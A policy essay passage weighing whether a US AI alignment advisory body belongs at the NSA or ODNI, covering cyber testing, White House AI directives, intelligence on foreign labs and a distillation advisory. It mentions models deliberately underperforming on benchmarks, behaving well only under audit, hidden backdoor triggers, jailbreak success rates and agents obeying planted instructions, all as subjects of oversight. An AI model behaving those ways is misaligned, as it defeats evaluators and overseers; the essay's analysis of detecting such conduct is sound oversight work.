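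The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, offers some of the same things with less secrecy. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026), and its agreements with five developers allow testing in classified settings (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). But a Georgetown analyst told Gold that the office has far fewer staff and less computing power than the large companies, and a senator asked in June about reports that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Still, access to unreleased models alone would not justify placing the panel at the NSA, whose real advantage over CAISI is its intelligence and its own experience of using the models.

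### A mandate for cyber capability

The order is about what models can do to computer systems and does not mention alignment or loss of control. AI agents appear only in a later section, on criminals who use them. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network when told to, but an alignment researcher wants to know whether it would do so without being told. Even a very capable model may never try. A mediocre model that tried often and failed would probably fall below the threshold, so the order would give officials no reason to examine it further.

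The best reply is that the NSA cannot do the cyber job properly without alignment research. If a model recognises the benchmark and deliberately underperforms, the director will underestimate its abilities and may leave it uncovered. Detecting deliberate underperformance is an alignment problem, and the director could use a solution immediately.

Cyber tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was scoring. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The testers also saw the models carry out original security research on their own for the first time. The models were working on their assigned task, so this was not evidence of misalignment, but it shows why somebody should read the test records as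 well as the scores. An alignment panel at the NSA could read the records of the classified benchmark for signs that a model had left its assigned target or misreported what it did.

This reply justifies a panel that checks the cyber benchmark, but not one with a general remit. Suppose the panel found that a model gives officials overconfident analysis, or quietly does worse work when asked to help examine its successor. The first problem might interest the AI Security Center if the model ran on a classified network, but no NSA office would be clearly responsible for the second. The director could ask the panel broader questions, since the center's definition appears only on a web page and nothing in the order forbids such questions, but a later director could just as easily stop asking them.

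### The agency as a customer

The NSA wants AI to help its analysts find what matters in the material it intercepts. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said in September that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI could speed up work that now takes days or weeks, according to Defense One. Under a national security directive from June, the intelligence and defence agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay. A panel at the NSA that advised waiting would contradict the directive and disappoint the agency's analysts.

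Officials could pressure the panel subtly, by postponing its questions until after a model was in use or by asking whether the model is secure, not whether it is honest. The Intelligence Science Board was in a similar position when it reviewed a cyber programme that its own director was promoting. The NSA also depends on a handful of companies for the best models, and an official who had just negotiated a contract with one of them might not welcome a report that embarrassed it.

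On the other hand, the NSA has a strong reason to want to know about defects in the models it uses. If a model sorts intercepts and leaves out an important one, the NSA suffers the consequences. Kosiba has said that a human will always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, but he was talking about compliance with surveillance law. Checking for omissions is harder. Analysts want the model because they cannot read everything, so they are unlikely to notice what it leaves out. An alignment panel could design a check, such as planting messages of known importance in the stream and counting how many the model passes on.

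Real use would also give the panel evidence that no benchmark can supply, such as how an agent behaves over months of ordinary work when it has little reason to suspect a test. This is a strong argument for having some alignment researchers close to the NSA's own systems. But good intentions will not remove the conflict of interest, so the panel would need the right to choose some of its own questions and to send its findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the director. Hickok (2026) observes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order itself requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

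### The interest in offence

A model that is good at finding software flaws is a danger to American networks, but it is also useful to the NSA, which gathers much of its intelligence by getting into foreign systems. According to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Small Wars Journal notes that the agency's use of it in offensive operations is unconfirmed.

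The NSA's interest in offensive uses of AI could distort the panel's advice. The panel might recommend that a developer train a model to refuse certain attacks when NSA operators want one that does not. It might also find a prompt that reliably makes a foreign model misbehave. The developer should know about the prompt, but the NSA might prefer to keep it for its own use. Panel members could lose these arguments without learning who had opposed them.

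Some commentators think the offensive interest is a good reason for the arrangement. Semafor's columnist argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of early access is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, but he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). His position seems more sensible, because the NSA's real need for early access does not mean it should be the only agency to judge what it finds.

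An alignment panel could also help the operators test whether their AI agents stay within instructions. An agent that strays from its target inside a foreign network could expose an operation or shut down a hospital's computers, and the operators would be held responsible. They would therefore probably listen to people who knew how to run such tests. They would have much less reason to let those people publish the tests, even though a company putting an agent on its customers' networks would need them just as much.

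## The Office of the Director of National Intelligence as host

ODNI can draw on reporting from all 18 intelligence organisations and report the results to the president, but it does not intercept communications or test AI models. Since October 2026 its director has also led the federal task force on AI. An alignment body there would be close to the people who make AI policy but far from the models. It would also join an office that has cut much of its staff since 2025 and closed its newest group of outside advisers.

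### Assessments that draw on every agency

The office combines intelligence mainly through the National Intelligence Council (NIC), whose officers are senior experts on a region or subject. They write National Intelligence Estimates, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* ranks as the highest and most formal strategic analysis in the intelligence community. In an estimate, the officers judge how an issue is likely to develop and sometimes set out several possible outcomes. Under the U.S. Code, the NIC must include the views of agencies that disagree.

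Suppose scattered reports suggest that a foreign laboratory has lost control of a model. The responsible NIC officer can task agencies for analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, and work with ODNI officials on new collection requirements, which may mean redirecting satellites. If the NSA suspected a theft and the CIA suspected a failed experiment, the NIC's estimate would record both opinions. Alignment researchers helping with the draft could suggest what evidence would distinguish the two explanations, and the officer could ask the agencies to look for it. A panel at the NSA could make the same suggestion, but it would have to persuade the other agencies to act on it.

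The law already allows outsiders to do this work. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) may include experts from the private sector, and it may hire others by contract for particular assessments. The director sets their security requirements and must avoid unduly intrusive ones where possible. A director who wanted alignment advice could therefore appoint two or three researchers without creating a board or asking Congress for a new law. But the appointees would serve at the director's pleasure, and contractors would answer the questions specified in their contracts, so neither group could easily choose what to examine.

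ODNI also has unusually direct access to the president. It is responsible for the President's Daily Brief, which contains the most important intelligence, and the director's duties include giving the president strategic assessments of adversaries' capabilities and intentions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A finding by an NSA panel would normally have to go through the NSA's director before reaching the president.

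The NIC's remit is less suited to alignment. Its estimates focus on foreign developments and do not directly compare American and foreign capabilities. A model that deceives its testers poses much the same technical problem whether it was built in China or the United States, and the best evidence about that problem will often come from American companies. An alignment body at ODNI would need a charter that allowed it to use that evidence.

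### No collectors and no laboratories

ODNI depends on other agencies for nearly everything it analyses. Its research agency, IARPA, pays other organisations to do research and has no large laboratory where visiting researchers could run experiments on models. The advisory body would have to borrow computers and models from the NSA, the Energy Department or AI companies.

A quarrel with the CIA shows how much this dependence can hurt ODNI. In June 2026, Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* reported that the CIA had stopped contributing to some NIC assessments, including some about the conflict with Iran. Its anonymous sources traced the quarrel to a task force that Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had set up in April 2025. The CIA thought the group was bypassing the usual rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence. ODNI officials complained that the CIA was blocking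 the group's access. Publicly, ODNI said the two agencies worked together every day.

Tensions eased after Gabbard left in June, but officials told The Straits Times in November that problems persisted (*'Little lily pads'*). The CIA's spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the NIC's work. A longer version of the same report, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, quotes an official who said the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again in recent months, so the breach may be healing.

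The DNI oversees the budget that funds the entire CIA, but this did not keep CIA analysts writing with the NIC. An alignment body would seek compartmented reports about foreign laboratories, which are harder to get than co-authors because the agencies that collected them would have to trust ODNI to handle them.

### Cuts and closures since 2025

Gabbard announced a large reduction of the office in 2025. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan lists four changes that bear on outside research:

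- ODNI eliminated the External Research Council, a group of senior advisers that the NIC's previous leaders had created in late 2024.
- It eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which did the NIC's long-range forecasting and wrote a report on global trends every four years.
- It decided to close the National Intelligence University and transfer its intelligence programmes to the National Defense University.
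- Gabbard directed IARPA to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts" that might not prove relevant.

The External Research Council was ODNI's closest equivalent to the proposed body, and it lasted about a year at most. ODNI described its members as politically appointed partisans who brought their biases into intelligence work. An earlier director had abolished the Intelligence Science Board in 2010, so anyone planning a new board at ODNI should expect the next director to review it with suspicion.

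ODNI's reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group is more worrying for alignment researchers. ODNI said a draft of the group's 2025 report broke professional standards to promote a political agenda that conflicted with the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet does not quote the draft, so readers cannot tell whether the work was bad or merely unwelcome. Forecasts of AI risk are also long-range and uncertain, and some will conflict with a president's priorities.

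ODNI also cut the centres that dealt with foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, arguing partly that the NIC or other offices already covered these subjects. By the time of the fact sheet, more than 500 staff had gone, nearly 30 per cent of the workforce, and the target was a reduction of close to 50 per cent. Those figures imply that the office started with roughly 1,700 people or a little more. ODNI expected to save at least $700 million a year. Some of the cuts may well have removed duplication, but they also gave the NIC more to cover.

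More cuts followed in 2026. In June, President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, acting director and told him to shrink the office. Pulte fired six political appointees and sent 45 career officials back to their home agencies (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026, *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*). The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees warned him that large cuts could endanger the office's mission. A Republican Senate staffer said Republicans liked him for his willingness to "gut the bureaucracy".

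Nobody outside the office can be sure how small it now is. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* reports that Pulte, shortly before he left, claimed to be cutting about 30 per cent of the staff compared with some weeks earlier, but that the New York Times doubted cuts on this scale had taken place. A small office could host an alignment body of a dozen people, but the body would need a few permanent staff who knew which agency held what. Officials on loan from other agencies often have that knowledge, and Pulte sent 45 of them home.

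### The June memorandum

President Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June 2026 directing the intelligence and defence agencies to adopt the newest AI models quickly. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum requires the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) places this duty on the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Defense Department, the intelligence community and any other agency with a national security role. The FBI therefore has the duty too, but the memorandum gives it no task of its own and mentions its director only as an addressee. These partnerships are part of the same push for rapid adoption, so they are mainly about buying AI and trying it out.

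A separate, more definite clause gave the DNI, the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary and the NSA Director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI. One threat it lists is malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. The partners may share threat intelligence, attack AI systems together to find weaknesses, vet company staff and do joint security research. An alignment body could learn a good deal from the joint exercises, but their purpose is to protect models from thieves and attackers.

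Other parts of the memorandum come closer to alignment, although they do not use the word. Agencies must prioritise research on "steerability", which the White House defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and on "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These are close to the usual meanings of alignment and control. The DNI must also help write a joint strategy for managing AI risk and, with the NSA, standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. He therefore has a broader official reason to want alignment advice than the NSA Director, whose reason comes from an order about hacking ability.

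Such advice could become urgent because agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent a supplier from cutting off the armed forces during a conflict. But a developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in its model may want to change the model at once. Officials deciding whether to approve the change would need people who could tell them how serious the flaw was and whether the change fixed it.

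The memorandum also partly addresses ODNI's lack of facilities. It calls for a plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for exchanges through which agencies can share data and models. It also starts work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, leads this work and only has to consult the DNI. A reserve could supply members for an alignment body but could not replace a standing one.

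The DNI shares almost all these tasks with the Defense Department or the NSA. The main exception is foreign AI. The memorandum directs him, in coordination with the agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. If the body's main subject were foreign AI, ODNI would be the natural host.

### The Super Intelligence Force

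Jay Clayton took the oath as DNI on 3 August 2026. According to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has dealt with cybersecurity but has never worked as an AI researcher.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent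 as members.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) instead counts from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, so the due date would be 12 February. The force must also examine how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026).

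The force's leaders began by warning the companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action. They issued the warning because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early notice of such problems. At the October meeting, the force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". According to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

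Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Companies agreed in the accord to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, and they set dates for putting the accord into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the terms:

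| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

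Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord remains nonbinding, and the phrase "aim to" would allow the companies to miss the last date. Still, the White House now uses "alignment" for something it expects companies to monitor. The stated purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is only part of alignment.

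### Advice to the person who coordinates policy

The case for putting an alignment body under Clayton is that he has to make decisions about alignment and could use help with them. Someone in government will have to judge whether an auditor can detect a model that behaves well only when it expects an audit. None of the force's four leaders is an alignment researcher. A body at ODNI could compare a company's incident report with intelligence about a similar accident abroad and tell Clayton the same week whether the two looked like the same failure.

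Some signs suggest that Clayton would listen. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that he had received mostly positive marks in Washington as the head of the force, though he had been in the job for only two weeks. Clayton compares AI to aviation, where he says the country promoted the industry and its safety together, and he says he promoted both investment and investor protection at the SEC. Someone who thinks this way has reason to want to know about AI's dangers, even if he is determined to keep building it.

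He has also taken a public position on whether AI companies should slow down, the most contentious question the body might raise. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together, and several of his rivals supported him. Trump dismissed their concerns as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that on 30 September Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that it would be unsound for the United States to back away while other countries went ahead. The force's charter also calls for preventing overregulation. If the body recommended a slowdown, its report would go to a man who had already rejected the idea and whose superior had ridiculed it. If the report were classified,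 he could shelve it and few people would know.

Clayton's argument depends partly on facts that intelligence agencies could check. Whether other countries would go ahead depends on how close their laboratories are, whether they can control what they build, and whether their governments are worried too. An alignment body with access to foreign intelligence might find evidence that changed his mind, or evidence that he was right, which advocates of a slowdown would need to hear. But he would be in charge of judging the evidence for his own policy.

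The body could reduce the problem by staying out of policy, as JASON does. It could report, as a technical finding, that no available test can show whether a particular model is concealing its aims. A director could accept that finding and still decide to go ahead, and it would be harder to dismiss than a recommendation to pause. But it would also help those who want to slow down, so the temptation to suppress it would remain.

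Intelligence officers have long tried to keep analysis separate from policy for this reason. Griffin traces the idea to Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst, who thought analysts should keep policymakers well informed and examine alternative courses "without indicating choice". Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, objected in 1995 that analysts sometimes used this independence to hide ignorance or bias. His objection has some force for alignment, because the experts disagree and officials should be able to question them closely. But Kent and Wolfowitz were describing analysts and policymakers as two separate groups, and Clayton now leads both. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's new job puts him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is very different work from warning the president about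 foreign threats.

### The dispute over the National Intelligence Council

The NIC's recent history is the best available evidence of what happens at ODNI when analysis contradicts policy. In April 2025 the NIC concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The administration had claimed the opposite to justify deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. In May, a week after ODNI released the assessment in response to a records request, Gabbard fired the NIC's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

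Her office gave ABC News a different reason, that the two opposed Trump, but offered no examples (*Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*). It told The Daily Beast that they were "unable to provide unbiased intelligence" (*Tulsi Fires Intel Officials for Calling BS on Mass Deportation Tactic*). New administrations often replace senior officials, and Lillis (2025) cautioned that nobody had established a link between the assessment and the firings (*Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*). Even so, analysts could easily have concluded, as Representative Jim Himes did, that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

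William Ruger, the ODNI official responsible for the NIC, left in June 2026, and several of the NIC's senior staff reportedly went with him. In July the administration released documents to support its claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, but the Associated Press concluded that they showed the opposite. Two former officials and one current official told The Straits Times that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts avoid, so their account is not evidence that anyone has softened an assessment of AI.

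The NIC's defenders deny that it was partisan. Gregory Treverton, a former chair, wrote in June 2026 that he did not know the politics of most of his staff, and that they worried constantly about slanting an assessment to suit a policymaker. Jonathan Panikoff, who once served on the NIC, called it "the heartbeat of apolitical US all-source analysis". Both men are obviously loyal to the institution, but they also know it from the inside, and ODNI has published little evidence to contradict them.

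Most of this happened before Clayton arrived, and he has since resumed some of the intelligence briefings that had lapsed. Griffin is still pessimistic about him because Clayton did not feel able to tell Congress at his confirmation hearing who had won the 2020 election. That is a fair reason to doubt that he would defend an unwelcome finding to the president, but a weaker one if the finding concerns a technical question in which the president has no personal stake.

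The office has safeguards against political pressure. *What They Want to Hear*, an article by a former CIA analyst in Homeland Security Newswire, lists analytic standards, layers of review, and ombudsmen who hear analysts' complaints. An ODNI organisation chart (2025) shows an Analytic Ombuds in place two weeks after Gabbard fired the heads of the NIC. An ombudsman can investigate a complaint about slanted analysis but cannot reinstate anyone who has been fired.

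Outside alignment researchers would be less vulnerable than Collins and Langan-Riekhof were, since a professor whom the DNI dismisses keeps her university post. But she would lose her access and so could not follow up her own findings. Sending reports to Congress as well as to the DNI would help only if the body could send them itself. Gabbard's office briefly stopped giving intelligence reports to lawmakers after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and did so again in January 2026 after the capture of Venezuela's former president.

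## What intelligence agencies can learn about foreign AI

Secret sources may provide the only evidence of an accident that a foreign laboratory hides, but they add much less about models that anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that many of China's flagship models can be downloaded. An alignment body inside an intelligence agency would therefore know much more than outsiders about some questions but little more about others.

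### From the source to the adviser

Satellite pictures are most useful for estimating computing power. A large AI data centre needs rows of cooling units and a lot of electrical equipment, much of it visible from above. An analyst can estimate how much heat the cooling units could remove, infer from that how much electricity the site uses, and divide by what each chip needs. If a site uses 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site can power about 50,000 chips.

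The pictures do not show which chips are inside or what they are doing. This matters particularly for China. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that plentiful electricity helps China run less efficient chips but cannot make up for its shortage of advanced ones, so an estimate of its computing capacity based on electricity alone could be much too high. The pictures also show almost nothing about a model's abilities or a laboratory's safety practices. After an accident, they might show that a site had gone cold, but a power cut could look the same.

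Chinese laboratories publish a good deal about their work. Their papers often give a model's size, training method and test scores, and their job advertisements suggest what they plan to do next. But companies choose what to disclose and what their figures include. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek explained in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run. A laboratory may also report the safety tests it passed and leave out accidents and the tests it failed.

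Intercepted communications can fill some of these gaps. Engineers' messages might contain an unreleased model's benchmark scores, an order for smuggled chips, or a manager's decision to skip a safety test. They are also among the most likely places to find the first signs of an accident. But encryption hides many messages, and the rest can be hard to interpret. An engineer who writes that an agent "ran away" may mean that it copied itself to another machine, or only that it got stuck in a loop and used up the month's computing budget.

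A human source can explain what such a message meant, and whether the laboratory's managers take safety seriously or only talk about it. But a source in the sales department may not know whether a model deceived its testers, and a paid source has a reason to exaggerate. Meetings with sources can also be months apart, which is too slow if an AI system is already out of control.

American AI companies also have evidence, because foreign laboratories use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tracing some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. DeepSeek had been using Claude to grade answers for training and to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. These requests partly show how DeepSeek trains its models and what it wants them to avoid. An alignment researcher could check whether a model trained on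 Claude's grades had learned to exploit Claude's mistakes as a grader.

The adviser would rarely see any of this in its original form. The collecting agency turns an intercept or a conversation into a report, describes the source vaguely to protect it, and may put the report in a compartment. Analysts then combine several reports into an assessment. An alignment researcher may end up reading only a judgement that the laboratory "probably" had a serious incident, without the engineer's own words, from which she might have worked out what went wrong.

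### What public weights can settle

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and study it without a secret source. Researchers can test it thousands of times to see whether it cheats on programming tasks, helps with dangerous requests, or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. They can also examine its internal computations.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, did some of this work in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). Officials reportedly told it later to stop publishing its findings. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models, ran them on its own servers and compared them with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek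 model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. Outside researchers could check much of this by running the same weights, though some of CAISI's tests were private.

Public weights do not show whether the laboratory has a stronger unreleased model, or how that model behaves. They reveal little about whether staff test models before using them internally, or what managers do when a test goes badly. Intelligence agencies may need secret sources to answer those questions, but they hardly need them for general questions about alignment, such as whether a training method makes models more honest.

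Sometimes the two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Suppose an open-weight model has a hidden trigger phrase that makes it write flawed code. Researchers with the weights might search for months without finding the phrase, because there are too many possible phrases to try. If an intercepted message contained it, they could confirm the problem in an afternoon. They could publish the result without mentioning the intercept, although the phrase itself might reveal the source.

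Governments may also tell each other about accidents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. According to Axios, the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help prevent either government from mistaking an AI system that escaped across a border for an attack. But China would decide what to report, and it could not report an accident that a laboratory had hidden from it. An alignment body could compare China's notices with US intelligence and look most closely at any accident that appeared in only one of them.

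### The advisory on distillation

The most detailed public example of what American agencies know about Chinese AI is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. To distil a model, a developer might send it 100,000 programming problems, collect its solutions, and train another, usually weaker, model to imitate them. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

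The White House had already accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the advisory, the agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

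According to the agencies, the companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and spread their requests over many accounts. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. In some prompts, they ask a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, so that their own model can learn the method as well as the answer. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some warning signs, such as accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user.

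This is more specific than most public intelligence, but it contains only conclusions and descriptions, so readers cannot check the account records or server logs behind them. Some of the material also seems to come from the companies that complained. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and reported that MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had published both details in February, along with the trick of asking for imagined reasoning.

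Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) explains that the company also shares findings with the authorities, so the advisory and the company's account may rest partly on the same evidence. That evidence would not be weak for this reason, since Anthropic could see the traffic directly and said that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls on chips, so it would be useful to know how much the NSA had confirmed independently.

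At least one passage in the advisory contains dates that don't fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January. It later updated both of its models, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the two American models still came out after the period the agencies gave. This looks like careless drafting and does little to undermine the main claim, but an outside reader could have caught it before publication by checking the release dates.

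Critics have made mistakes about dates too. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3, although export controls shut down Anthropic's best models for part of the summer. A developer can also add distilled data in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch. The joke therefore does not refute the accusation, though the AI experts in the article who complained that officials had not justified it were right to ask for evidence.

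The claim about the Chinese government is weaker than the claims about the companies. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so if the agencies followed this standard, they allowed a substantial chance that they were wrong. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) also points out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. But CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

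On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which has denied building its models through distillation. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had published logs or account records to support this, and that similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other. Asking to see the logs may be one of the more useful things cleared advisers could do.

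For alignment, what a distilled model inherits matters more than who broke the terms of use. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. CAISI's results for DeepSeek are consistent with this but do not show that distillation was the cause, because DeepSeek may have done less safety training. Researchers without a clearance could test Anthropic's claim by distilling a model and comparing the copy with the original.

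However, the agencies' advice to AI companies could make some safety research harder. They recommended that companies quietly alter or weaken their answers to suspected distillers. A researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions to test its honesty may look like a distiller, and altered or weakened answers would spoil her results. The agencies want companies to tell legitimate researchers about such changes, but SecureWorld notes that the two groups are hard to tell apart.

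### Two reports, or one report twice

The overlap between Anthropic's account and the advisory illustrates a general problem. Two reports are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but no stronger if the second repeats the first.

Suppose an adviser gives a 10 per cent chance that a foreign laboratory has hidden a loss-of-control incident, and then receives a report of panic among the laboratory's engineers. Such a report would appear 60 per cent of the time if there had been an incident and 20 per cent of the time if there had not, because a theft or a drill can also cause panic.

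Of 1,000 situations like this, 100 would involve an incident, and 60 of those would produce a report. The other 900 would involve no incident, but 180 of them would also produce a report. Only 60 of the 240 reports would be right, so one report raises the chance of an incident from 10 to 25 per cent.

If a second, independent report arrives, the adviser can apply the same percentages again. Sixty per cent of the 60 true cases is 36, and 20 per cent of the 180 false cases is also 36, so the chance rises to 50 per cent. But if the second report comes from the same source as the first, it appears in all 240 cases, and the chance stays at 25 per cent.

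| What the adviser has | Cases with an incident | Cases without one | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One report | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Two reports from one source | 60 | 180 | 25% |

An adviser who does not know the sources cannot tell whether the answer is 25 or 50 per cent, because the two reports could read the same in either case. Even reports from different agencies might have the same origin. For example, the CIA might have recruited an engineer whose phone calls the NSA was intercepting.

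Averaging the two answers would also be a mistake. Suppose that, before a second report arrives, the adviser thinks it equally likely that any such report would be independent or a repeat. In 1,000 situations with repeats there would be 240 pairs of reports, 60 of them right. In 1,000 situations with independent sources there would be 72 pairs, 36 of them right. Altogether 96 of the 312 pairs are right, which is about 31 per cent, while the average of the two answers is 37.5 per cent. The average is too high because repeats produce more pairs, so the arrival of a second report is itself some evidence that it is a repeat.

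This has happened with serious consequences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose information reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports. He later admitted that he had invented his story.

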